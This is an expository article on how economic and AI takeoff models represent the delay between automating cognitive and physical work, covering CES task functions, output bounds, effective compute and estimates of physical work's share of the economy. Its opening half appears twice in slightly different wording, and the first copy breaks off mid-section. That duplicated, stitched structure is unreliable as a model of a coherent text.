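# How economic and takeoff models of AI represent the lag in physical automation

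## What the models have to represent

Models of AI takeoff describe mathematically how quickly artificial intelligence could take over the work people now do and how this would affect economic output. Economists and AI forecasters build them mainly from a description of the work an economy needs and a rule for how much of that work machines can do in a given year. They usually base the rule on experience with work done on computers. The models must also account for physical work, which means moving or handling things, and they differ considerably in where they include it.

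AI already writes software, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. If AI goes on to do all office work, engineering design and planning of experiments, but still cannot lay a pipe or handle samples in a wet lab, where people work with chemicals and living cells, a model has to represent how much output rises in the meantime and how long that period lasts. Its length is the physical lag, the time between AI being able to do nearly all cognitive tasks and machines being able to do nearly all physical tasks at a competitive cost.

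### Output as a collection of tasks

How much output rises depends on how badly the rest of the economy needs pipes. Growth economists have a standard device for this, the task-based production function, which Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out in a simple form in their review of the growth literature. Picture all the work in the economy as a long row of tasks. People or machines complete some amount of each, and output is a kind of average of those amounts, one that leans towards whichever tasks get the least:

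Y = A × ( ∫₀¹ Tᵢ^ρ di )^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is general productivity, and Tᵢ is the amount of task i done, with the tasks numbered along a line from 0 to 1. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. The substitution parameter ρ sets how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At ρ = 1 the tasks add up, so extra software can fully replace missing pipes. Below zero the tasks complement each other, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, output depends only on the scarcest task. Many papers instead give the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), which is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of two tasks when their relative price changes by 1%. A ρ of −0.5 means an elasticity of two thirds, and a ρ of −1 means one half.

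In an economy where half the tasks are software and half are pipe-laying, with ρ = −1, doubling the amount of software raises output by a third, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 82%. No amount of software will more than double output, because pipe-laying is a bottleneck task, one that machines cannot yet do and that nothing else can replace. Economists also use the terms "weak links" and "Baumol effects" for this kind of constraint.

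### How much partial automation can add

All this holds only while programmers keep programming. If AI does their work, they can move to physical jobs such as laying pipes, which changes the calculation. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives two formulas for this case, and most of the reasoning about partial automation relies on them.

Start with 100 workers and 100 tasks, one worker on each. AI takes over 50 tasks. The 50 workers it displaces move across, so each remaining task now has two workers and yields twice as much. If there are enough copies of the AI to keep pace on the other 50 tasks, every task in the economy has doubled, and so has output. For any automated share x, this reasoning gives the smallest rise:

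1/(1−x)

Now let the number of AI copies grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, a huge Tᵢ raised to the power ρ shrinks to nothing, and the automated tasks drop out of the integral. Only the human tasks remain, each with 1/(1−x) times its old workforce. What is left simplifies to the largest possible rise:

(1/(1−x))^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. With half the tasks automated, output rises by a factor of at least 2 and at most 2³ = 8. Moving the workers to the remaining tasks contributes a factor of 2, and abundant AI contributes up to another factor of 4. Reaching the maximum would take unlimited AI, but if each automated task receives a hundred times as much work as each human one, output still rises by a factor of about 6.6.

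The same arithmetic for other values shows how strongly the answer depends on the last few tasks:

| Share of tasks AI takes over | Smallest rise | Largest rise, ρ = −0.5 | Largest rise, ρ = −1 | Largest rise, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 16 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 8,000 times | 400 times | 89 times |

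People draw opposite conclusions from such a table. Binder argues from the bottom row that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, stresses that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. Both are right about the formula, but they differ over how long it will take to reach the last rows.

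The smallest rise depends on workers changing jobs, so it isn't guaranteed. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, lets users choose whether displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks or never move. With half the tasks automated and ρ = −0.5, ruling out movement lowers the ceiling from 8 times to 4, and an AI that only matches the people it replaces adds nothing. Epoch AI calls the case without movement extremely conservative and expects the choice to make only a modest difference to the path of growth. Worker movement matters more for a physical lag than for most others, though, because the outcome then depends on how many software engineers can become pipefitters, and how soon.

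The ceiling has a different weakness, which is that nobody has measured ρ for tasks directly. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) borrows a range from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States. Those estimates give an elasticity of 0.45 to 0.87, which puts ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. For an economy with half its tasks automated, the ceiling then lies anywhere from 3.6 to about 200 times. Near the top of that range, assuming unlimited AI also overstates output. At ρ = −0.15, a million times as much work on each automated task as on each human one yields only about 90 times the output. More generally, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI contributes at most nine times the human input on any task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated.

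### Levels and growth rates

The two formulas give the change in the level of output, but not how long that change takes. Much of the debate is about the growth rate of output, particularly explosive growth. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) defines this as growth of world output by 30% a year, ten times the recent rate. The world economy would then double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Erdil and Besiroglu use a slightly stricter definition, in which output in a given year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a crash does not count.

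A one-time rise in the level of output can look like explosive growth if it happens quickly. An eightfold rise averages about 30% a year if it takes eight years, but only 11% a year if it takes 20. Economists call a one-time rise a "level effect" and a lasting change in the growth rate a "growth effect".

Level effects can also follow one another closely enough to look like steady growth. Trammell and Korinek show that output grows exponentially if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, provided there is plenty of capital to do the automated ones. By their formula, with ρ = −0.5, automating only about 8% of the remaining tasks a year would produce explosive growth. A physical lag interrupts this process, because x stops rising once AI does all the cognitive tasks and machines cannot yet take over the others. Output then settles below the ceiling for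 that x and stays there until robots can do physical tasks, apart from whatever AI-led research adds to general productivity.

The phase after that is a true growth effect. When no essential task needs a person, machines can make more machines, and output can grow as fast as the number of machines. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest version of this economy, the growth rate depends only on how many machines a machine can build in a year and how much of the proceeds people reinvest. The physical lag therefore determines both how long output stays on the plateau and when the second kind of growth can begin.

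### Effective compute

The production function takes the automated share x as given. Takeoff models have to explain where x comes from, and most of them derive it from effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. If an algorithm from 2025 needs a tenth of the operations that a 2020 algorithm needed for the same result, then each operation in 2025 counts as ten. Davidson writes the effective compute behind the largest AI training run as a product:

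effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Training an AI with more effective compute lets it do more kinds of task, which raises x. Running the AI also takes compute, and the amount available determines how many copies can work on the automated tasks, and therefore where output falls between the two bounds. That amount is still far from unlimited. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The world has roughly that many human researchers.

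*GATE* cites studies finding that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, so efficiency improves tenfold every two and a half to four and a half years. Much of that evidence comes from image recognition and language. Applying the same multiplier to a machine that handles pipes is an assumption, which is convenient because it lets a modeller put every task on one scale.

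### Where a physical delay can enter

There are six places to put the lag, and several models use more than one.

The way a model defines tasks can hide the lag in physical automation. Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. When a plumber works out what is under the sink, that is cognitive work, and only the handling is excluded. A forecast of AI doing 100% of cognitive tasks therefore gives no date for automating the handling. Epoch AI's *GATE* doesn't separate manual from cognitive work, so reaching 100% there includes the physical work too. Estimates of how much of the economy is physical work also depend on how tasks are defined. In weak-link models, such as the one in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the delay comes from whichever tasks machines take over last, whether or not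 they are physical.

Physical tasks may also need more computation. Erdil (2024) takes this approach in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, starting from the old observation that tasks people find easy are often hard to automate. Automation also depends on compute in Davidson's takeoff model and GATE. Both use a FLOP gap, the increase in effective compute needed to go from AI that can do a first substantial share of tasks to AI that can do all of them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) isolates this mechanism in a small model. Bara supposes that an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ operations to replicate if it is cognitive and 10²¹ if it is physical. The lag is then the time it takes the world's computing power to grow by a factor of ten million. If computing power grows at 22% a year, cognitive work is automated after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, a lag of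 about 80 years.

That result depends almost entirely on two inputs: the growth rate of computing capacity and the computation required for physical work. Trammell and Korinek cite a doubling of AI computing capacity about every ten months, and at that pace the same factor of ten million takes 19 years. Better algorithms would shorten that further. The computation assumed for physical work also looks too high. Bara's figure is nearly 300 times the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the entire human brain, which is enough to do a plumber's work. Bara also considers the case where some physical tasks require infinite computation, so the lag never ends.

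A third option is to treat machines as a separate input. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* is a clean example.

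## What the models have to represent

Models of AI takeoff describe mathematically how quickly AI could take over the work that people now do, and how this would affect economic output. Economists and AI forecasters build them mainly from a description of the work an economy needs and a rule for how much of that work machines can do in a given year. They base the rule mostly on experience with AI that works on a computer. The models also have to include physical work, which means moving or handling things, and they differ a good deal in where they put it.

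AI already writes software, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. AI could go on to do all office work, engineering design and planning of experiments, but still be unable to lay a pipe or handle the samples in a wet lab, where people work with chemicals and living cells. Models have to represent how long this period lasts and how much output rises during it. The physical lag is the time between AI being able to do nearly all cognitive tasks and machines being able to do nearly all physical tasks at a competitive cost.

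### Output as a collection of tasks

How much output rises depends on how badly the rest of the economy needs pipes. Growth economists have a standard device for this, the task-based production function, which Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out in a simple form in their review of the growth literature. Picture all the work in the economy as a long row of tasks. People or machines complete some amount of each, and output is a kind of average of those amounts, one that leans towards whichever tasks get the least:

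Y = A × ( ∫₀¹ Tᵢ^ρ di )^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is general productivity, and Tᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines complete, with the tasks numbered along a line from 0 to 1. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. The substitution parameter ρ determines how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At ρ = 1 the tasks add up, so extra software fully replaces the missing pipes. Below zero the tasks complement each other, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, output depends increasingly on the scarcest task alone. Many papers instead give the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−ρ). It is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of two tasks when their relative price changes by 1%. A ρ of −0.5 means an elasticity of two thirds, and a ρ of −1 means one half.

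In an economy where half the tasks are software and half are pipe-laying, with ρ = −1, doubling the amount of software raises output by a third, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 82%. No amount of software can more than double output, because pipe-laying is a bottleneck task, one that machines cannot yet do and that nothing else can replace. Economists also use the terms "weak links" and "Baumol effects" for this problem.

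### How much partial automation can add

This holds only while programmers keep programming. If AI does their work, they can move to physical jobs such as laying pipes, which changes the calculation. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a pair of formulas for this case.

Start with 100 workers and 100 tasks, one worker on each. AI takes over 50 tasks. The 50 workers it displaces move across, so each remaining task now has two workers and yields twice as much. If there are enough copies of the AI to keep pace on the other 50 tasks, every task in the economy has doubled, and so has output. For any automated share x, this reasoning gives the smallest rise:

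1/(1−x)

Now let the number of AI copies grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, a huge Tᵢ raised to the power ρ shrinks to nothing, and the automated tasks drop out of the integral. Only the human tasks remain, each with 1/(1−x) times its old workforce. What is left simplifies to the largest possible rise:

(1/(1−x))^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. With half the tasks automated, output therefore becomes at least 2 times as large, and at most 2³ = 8 times as large if AI is unlimited. Moving workers to the remaining tasks contributes a factor of 2, and abundant AI contributes up to another factor of 4. If each automated task receives only a hundred times as much work as each human task, output still becomes about 6.6 times as large.

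The same arithmetic for other values shows how strongly the answer depends on the last few tasks:

| Share of tasks AI takes over | Smallest rise | Largest rise, ρ = −0.5 | Largest rise, ρ = −1 | Largest rise, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 16 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 8,000 times | 400 times | 89 times |

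People draw opposite conclusions from numbers like these. Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, emphasizes that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. The formula is compatible with both views, which differ on how long the last tasks will take to automate.

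The smallest rise is not guaranteed, because it depends on workers changing jobs. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, lets users assume either that displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks or that they never move. If they never move, with half the tasks automated and ρ = −0.5, the ceiling on output falls from 8 times its starting level to 4 times, and an AI that only matches the people it replaces adds nothing. Epoch AI calls that case extremely conservative and expects the choice of assumption to make only a modest difference to the path of growth. A lag in physical automation is a hard test of that expectation, because displaced workers would have to move into physical jobs, and it matters how many software engineers, for example, can become pipefitters and how soon.

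The ceiling is uncertain because it depends on ρ, for which Davidson describes the evidence as only weakly relevant. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) borrows a range from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States. These estimates put the elasticity at 0.45 to 0.87, and so ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. For an economy with half its tasks automated, the ceiling then lies anywhere from 3.6 times to about 200 times. Near the top of that range, assuming unlimited AI can also substantially overstate output. At ρ = −0.15, a million times as much work on each automated task as on each human one yields only about 90 times the output. Finite AI input limits output even when every task is automated. In the paper's example, AI contributes at most nine times the human input on any task, so output can rise at most tenfold.

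### Levels and growth rates

The two formulas give the change in the level of output, but not how long that change takes. Much of the debate is about how fast output grows, and especially about explosive growth, which *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) defines as world output growing by 30% a year. That is ten times the recent rate, and it would double the world economy every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Erdil and Besiroglu tighten the definition slightly by requiring output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a crash does not count.

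Economists call a one-time rise in the level of output a "level effect" and a lasting change in its growth rate a "growth effect". A level effect can look like explosive growth if it happens quickly. An eightfold rise in output averages 30% growth a year if it takes about eight years, but 11% if it takes 20. In either case, the extra growth ends once output reaches the new level.

Level effects can also follow one another closely enough to look like steady growth. Trammell and Korinek show that output grows exponentially if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, as long as there is plenty of capital to do the automated ones. By their formula, with ρ = −0.5, taking over about 8% of the remaining tasks a year would be enough for explosive growth. With a physical lag, x stops rising once AI has taken over all the cognitive tasks. Output then approaches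 the ceiling for that x and stays below it until machines can start on the physical tasks, apart from whatever AI-led research adds to general productivity.

After that, automation raises the growth rate itself. When no essential task needs a person, machines can make more machines, and output can grow as fast as the stock of machines does. In the simplest economy of this kind that Trammell and Korinek describe, the growth rate depends on how many machines a machine can build in a year and how much of the proceeds people reinvest. The physical lag therefore determines both how long output stays on the plateau and when this self-sustaining growth can begin.

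### Effective compute

The production function takes the automated share x as given. Takeoff models have to explain where x comes from, and Davidson's and Epoch AI's derive it from effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. If an algorithm from 2025 needs a tenth of the operations that a 2020 algorithm needed for the same result, then each operation in 2025 counts as ten. Davidson writes the effective compute behind the largest AI training run as a product:

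effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Increasing the effective compute used in training yields an AI that can do more kinds of task, which raises x. The compute available to run the AI determines how many copies can work on the automated tasks, and therefore where output falls between the two bounds. This compute is still far from unlimited. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

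Studies that Epoch AI cites in *GATE* find that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, which is a tenfold gain in efficiency every two and a half to four and a half years. Much of that evidence comes from image recognition and language. Modellers who apply the same efficiency gains to a machine that handles pipes are making an assumption, which is convenient because it lets them put every task on one scale.

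### Where a physical delay can enter

There are six places to put the lag, and several models use more than one.

How a model defines a task can obscure the lag in physical automation. Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's work is therefore partly cognitive, since the plumber has to understand what is under the sink, and only the physical handling is excluded. A forecast that AI can do 100% of cognitive tasks therefore doesn't say when machines will do the handling. Epoch AI's *GATE* doesn't separate manual from cognitive work, so 100% there includes the handling, and the two forecasts describe different events. Estimates of how much of the economy is physical work also depend on how tasks are classified. In weak-link models, such as the one in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I*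 (2026), the delay comes from whichever tasks machines take over last, whether or not they are physical.

Physical tasks may also need more computation. Erdil (2024) takes this approach in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, starting from the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines. In Davidson's takeoff model and in GATE, automation also depends on compute, through the FLOP gap. This is the distance in effective compute between AI that can do a first substantial share of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, isolates the mechanism with a small model, which assumes that an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ operations if it is cognitive and 10²¹ if it is physical. The lag is then the time the world's computing power takes to grow by a factor of ten million, the ratio of the two. At 22% growth a year, cognitive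 work is automated after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, a lag of about 80 years.

That result depends almost entirely on the growth rate of computing capacity and the ratio of computing requirements. Trammell and Korinek cite a doubling of AI computing capacity about every ten months, which would produce the same ten-million-fold increase in 19 years. Better algorithms would shorten that time further. The computation assumed for physical work also looks too high, because Bara's figure is nearly 300 times the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the entire human brain, and a plumber does physical work with one brain. Bara also considers the case where some physical tasks require infinite computation and the lag never ends.

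Some modellers treat machines as a separate input. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), output comes from combining physical capital, including robots and chips, with cognitive work by people or AI. The two are complements, so adding AI without adding machines raises output by less and less. Davidson reserves a fixed fraction of tasks for machines and equipment, and neither people nor AI can do those tasks. In *GATE*, the capital stock is costly to expand quickly. The physical objections to explosive growth mostly apply here, as shortages of capital, energy or land. This kind of delay ends through investment, without the need for new inventions.

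A cruder choice is to assume a fixed lag, with robotics arriving, say, five years after cognitive automation. This requires no data on robots, but it rules out by assumption that a very large number of AI engineers might speed up robotics. The fixed lag is the main alternative to the industrial explosion that the research organisation Forethought describes, in which the pace depends on how fast machines can build machines.

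That pace is the robot doubling time, the time an automated industrial system takes to produce a second system of its own size. Estimates of how fast a robot workforce could grow also depend on it. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, which leaves only the hardware to build. Binder calculates from American production data that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. The first doubling of total production would take several years, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools that make them.

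An experimental bottleneck limits research progress to the speed of experiments, equipment or computation, however much thinking AI supplies. Davidson includes one for software, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Studies of research that has to wait for laboratory work attribute the whole delay to this bottleneck. In the extreme case that Trammell and Korinek describe, experiments must be done in sequence, so adding researchers raises the rate of technical progress towards a ceiling but never past it. An experimental bottleneck can also lengthen the other delays, since better robots and cheaper chips both depend on research.

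## How much of the economy is physical work

How far output can rise before machines take over physical work depends on how much of the economy that work makes up. Nobody measures this share directly, because statistical agencies count workers and wages by occupation, and most occupations mix physical tasks with work at a screen. Epoch AI's *GATE* paper acknowledges that there are no good measures of the value of physical tasks. Researchers therefore start from descriptions of what people do at work, nearly always those in O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists about 19,000 tasks across almost 1,000 occupations.

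In a study for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett used O\*NET to estimate what would happen if AI automated only remote work, which is roughly the situation during a physical lag. He counted work as remote if a person could do it entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. This is narrower than Davidson's definition of a cognitive task, which also includes the mental part of a plumber's job. Barnett had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o label every task as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. The model labelled 34% of tasks as remote. An AI that did all remote work would change many jobs but fully replace few, since the five most important tasks are all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three are all remote in 18%.

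In the 34% figure, every task counts equally, regardless of how many people do it. Barnett doesn't calculate a share by wages. The study quotes a wage figure of 46%, but it comes from older work that classified whole jobs.

### Jobs that people can do at home

That older work is *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), which the economists Dingel and Neiman wrote in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic to find out which jobs could continue under lockdown. They used O\*NET's surveys of workers to define 15 conditions, any one of which rules a job out. For example, a job is ruled out if most respondents work outdoors every day, or if handling and moving objects is very important to it. By this test, 37% of American jobs can be done entirely at home. These jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46% of wages.

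Dingel and Neiman call the result an upper bound, because their conditions exclude only jobs that clearly can't be done at home. As a measure of physical work, it errs in both directions. It counts childcare workers, couriers and 98% of teachers as able to work from home, and reclassifying the teachers would lower the 37% by about six percentage points. It also excludes any job in which working directly with the public is very important, even if the work isn't physical. Travel agents and telephone operators are both classed as unable to work from home. Contact with the public is the only reason for excluding 8.6% of American jobs, and counting all of those as remote would raise the share to about 46%. That would be too high, since some of those workers presumably handle goods as well.

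Barnett suggests that the pandemic explains much of the gap between the earlier estimate of 37% of jobs and the newer study's 13% to 18% of occupations. In 2020, people accepted remote versions of services they would normally have wanted in person. The newer study was designed to identify tasks that an AI agent could do by operating a computer.

### Splitting tasks into parts

A single O\*NET task, such as "Diagnose and repair heating systems", can mix physical and non-physical work, so a yes-or-no label misdescribes half of it. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026), a George Washington University working paper, uses O\*NET's list of detailed work activities to split 18,796 tasks into 23,850 parts. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rated each part from 0 to 4 for how much reasoning it needs, how physically demanding it is for a machine, and how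 far regulation restricts the use of AI. When the models disagreed, they received one another's reasoning and rated the part again. The heating task splits into a purely digital diagnosis that takes judgement and a repair that follows a procedure but requires manual work in an unpredictable place.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga then weighted each part by the number of people in the occupation and an estimate of the time they spend on it:

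| Physical demand | Share of US working time |
|---|---|
| None: purely digital | 48.9% |
| Sensing or moving around, without handling objects | 14.8% |
| Handling objects in a predictable, engineered setting | 16.2% |
| Handling objects in a variable setting | 19.5% |
| Sensing, moving and handling at once, under time pressure | 0.6% |

Physical work takes up 51% of working time if it includes everything that isn't purely digital, and 36% if it includes only handling objects. (The paper's discussion at one point gives 31.6% for the handling rows, but they add up to 36.3%.) According to the paper's reasoning ratings from March 2026, AI could already handle the reasoning in any part of a task that didn't require specialist expertise. Only about 4% of working time is purely digital and requires such expertise, so most of the work AI still couldn't do was out of reach because it was physical.

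The ratings are reasonably stable. When Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga repeated the whole procedure on 420 tasks, the runs agreed on the physical level 89% of the time. O\*NET is a bigger problem, because its descriptions can be years out of date. It still lists developing film as a task for photographers and filing papers with court clerks as a task for paralegals, though many courts now require paralegals to file electronically. Old descriptions like these make work look more physical than it is.

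Other recent classifications of O\*NET tasks show that the share counted as physical depends heavily on how the test is worded. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether an AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, by practising in a simulated environment with automatic feedback. It gives zero to the 43.9% of tasks that fail a test of physical feasibility, because they have no digital version to practise on. The remaining 56% count as not physical, whereas Barnett classes only 34% as remote, though both figures are unweighted counts of tasks from the same database. One likely reason for the gap is that some tasks require a person to be present but involve no manual work. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) uses a three-level scale whose lowest level covers complex emotional work and creative synthesis as well as physical manipulation, so a modeller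 who treated all the lowest scores as physical work would wrongly include some of the work of novelists.

### One nurse, several answers

The physical share of a nurse's job depends on how finely the work is divided. By Dingel and Neiman's test, almost all nursing is physical, since only 5% of healthcare practitioners' jobs can be done from home. Four of a nurse's tasks are monitoring vital signs, documenting patient information, checking for drug interactions, and administering controlled drugs. Documenting and checking are screen work, so counted by task, half of this work is physical. Monitoring can be split further into attaching a sensor, which needs hands, and interpreting the readings, which doesn't. If those two parts count equally, the physical share falls to 37.5%.

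Weighting tasks by time can raise the physical share again. If giving drugs takes half the shift and monitoring a quarter, 62.5% of the nurse's hours are physical. Weighting those hours by wages changes nothing within a job that has one hourly wage, but it matters across the economy, because an hour of nursing then counts for more than an hour of dishwashing. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) reports that manual occupations account for 44% of American employment but only 30% of earnings. Weighting by value added would give a different share, since value added includes what the hospital earns on its scanners and buildings, but none of these estimates uses it. A model that treats machines as a separate input can use wages, but one that assigns all output to tasks needs value added.

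Kording and Marinescu's definition of the physical sector also doesn't match their measure of it. They include surgery, classroom teaching and courtroom advocacy because someone has to be there in person. But they estimate the sector's size from the 29.6% of workers who need their feet or legs for the job, and note that a similar share, 34%, don't use a keyboard. Many teachers and lawyers do use one and would be left out of the 34%, so about 30% is probably too low for the sector they describe.

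### Outside the United States

O\*NET describes occupations as they are done in the United States, and the same occupation can involve different work elsewhere. For example, software can't simply take over a nurse's documentation of patient information in a clinic with paper records and no internet connection. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification of American jobs to 85 other countries and found that people could do more than 40% of jobs at home in Sweden and the United Kingdom, but fewer than 25% in Mexico and Turkey. The true differences are probably larger, because the method accounts for each country's mix of occupations but assumes that each occupation involves the same work everywhere. The economist Fernando Saltiel used surveys of what workers in poorer countries actually do and estimated that people could do about 5% of jobs at home in Ghana and 9% in Laos, compared with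 14% and 21% based on the American descriptions.

Economists at the International Labour Organization asked labour-market experts from many countries which jobs could be done from home, and estimated from their answers that 18% of the world's workers had such jobs. *Working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Soares, Bonnet and Berg, 2021) breaks this down into 27% in high-income countries, 17% in middle-income countries and 13% in low-income ones. It also compares the estimate with household surveys from the second quarter of 2020, which implied that 17.4% of the world's workers, or 558 million people, were working from home. The two figures are close, but the surveys cover only 31 countries and exclude China, India and Indonesia. A World Bank working paper by Garrote Sanchez, Gomez Parra and colleagues also takes internet access into account. It estimates that one in five jobs worldwide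 can be done from home, but only one in 26 in low-income countries.

Working at home is also a worse proxy for cognitive work in poor countries. According to an earlier VoxEU article on the International Labour Organization's estimates, 7.9% of the world's workforce worked from home before the pandemic, and most of them were not teleworkers. They included embroidery stitchers and people who hand-roll beedis, a kind of cigarette.

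All these world figures count workers. A model of world output needs to weight countries by what they produce. Since rich countries have more remote work and produce far more per worker, the physical share of world output must be lower than the 80% or so of jobs that people can't do at home. Nobody seems to have calculated that share. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) provides some of the data needed to do so. It rates 18,797 O\*NET tasks separately for each country and records whether the technology that would automate each task is physical, such as a robot, or software.

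### What automating remote work would add

Barnett turns the 34% into an estimate of output with a version of the CES function that has only two inputs:

Y = A × ( α R^ρ + (1−α) N^ρ )^(1/ρ)

In Barnett's model, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of all other work, and α is the weight of remote work, which he sets at 0.34. He assumes that AI multiplies R by 100 to 1,000, and that half of the displaced remote workers find other work, which adds to N. Increasing R that much would take tens of billions of digital workers, and Barnett thinks there could be enough chips for this in the early 2030s. American output roughly doubles if the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 0.5 (ρ = −1), and grows more than tenfold if it is 10 (ρ = 0.9).

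The lower estimate, roughly a doubling of output, uses ρ = −1, at which the term for remote work almost vanishes once R is large. The workers who switch raise N by about 26%, so output rises by a factor of 1.26/0.66, or about 1.9. It would rise 1.5-fold if nobody switched and 2.3-fold if everybody did. Over a decade, a doubling means growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold rise means about 26%, a little short of explosive growth. Neither estimate includes the general productivity gains AI might bring by speeding up research, so Barnett considers even the higher one conservative in that respect.

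Setting α to 34% is questionable because that figure is a share of the number of tasks, while α in this function stands for remote work's share of the value of all work. Dingel and Neiman's figures fit better. If remote jobs are 37% of employment and receive 46% of wages, the low estimate rises from 1.9-fold to 2.4-fold.

But the elasticity matters much more than α, and there is little evidence for its value. Barnett favours the high value, mainly because of the pandemic. About a third of American workers went home, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. Fitting the function to American data gave an elasticity of 12.9, though Barnett advises treating this number with great caution. Most people who went home kept doing the same tasks, so they weren't substituting remote work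 for physical work. Accountants, for example, weren't doing extra accounting to make up for missing deliveries. Barnett acknowledges this reading, but replies that it would mean more work is remote than the labels suggest, so automating it would still have a very large effect. That is a fair reply, but it supports a higher α rather than an elasticity of 10. Dingel and Neiman themselves expected important complementarities between the jobs that could move home and those that couldn't.

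Barnett's other argument uses skilled and unskilled labour as a stand-in for remote and non-remote work. A review of 682 estimates found that most put the elasticity between 1 and 3, and perhaps nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias. But surgeons and nurses are skilled and don't work remotely, and an elasticity that describes ordinary changes in the workforce may not hold when one input grows a thousandfold. The low value of 0.5 comes from studies of food and other goods, which Barnett picked as the most pessimistic comparison available. Kording and Marinescu use a similar value, 0.6, as their baseline. They borrow it from estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing and say that no direct measurement exists. With so little evidence, an elasticity below 1 seems the safer assumption for an economy that still needs people to move, build and repair things.

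### Why today's share will not last

These shares reflect today's prices, and cheap cognitive work would change them. Cognitive work's share of the economy could then shrink or grow, as Barnett illustrates with farming and textiles. Farming once made up most of the economy in many countries, but as machines made food cheap, people spent the savings on other things, and farming is now 1% to 2% of American GDP. British textiles also became cheap during the Industrial Revolution, but people bought so much more cloth that the industry's share of the economy grew.

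Which of these happens to cognitive work depends on whether the elasticity is below or above 1. Suppose physical work starts with 66% of income and nobody changes jobs. At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as much remote work raises the physical share to 95%, and a hundred times as much raises it to 99.5%. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the share stays at 66%, and at 10, a hundredfold increase cuts it to 3%. A modeller who holds the physical share of the economy constant while AI gets cheaper is therefore assuming an elasticity of 1, perhaps unintentionally. The modeller can instead hold α and ρ fixed and derive the share from them.

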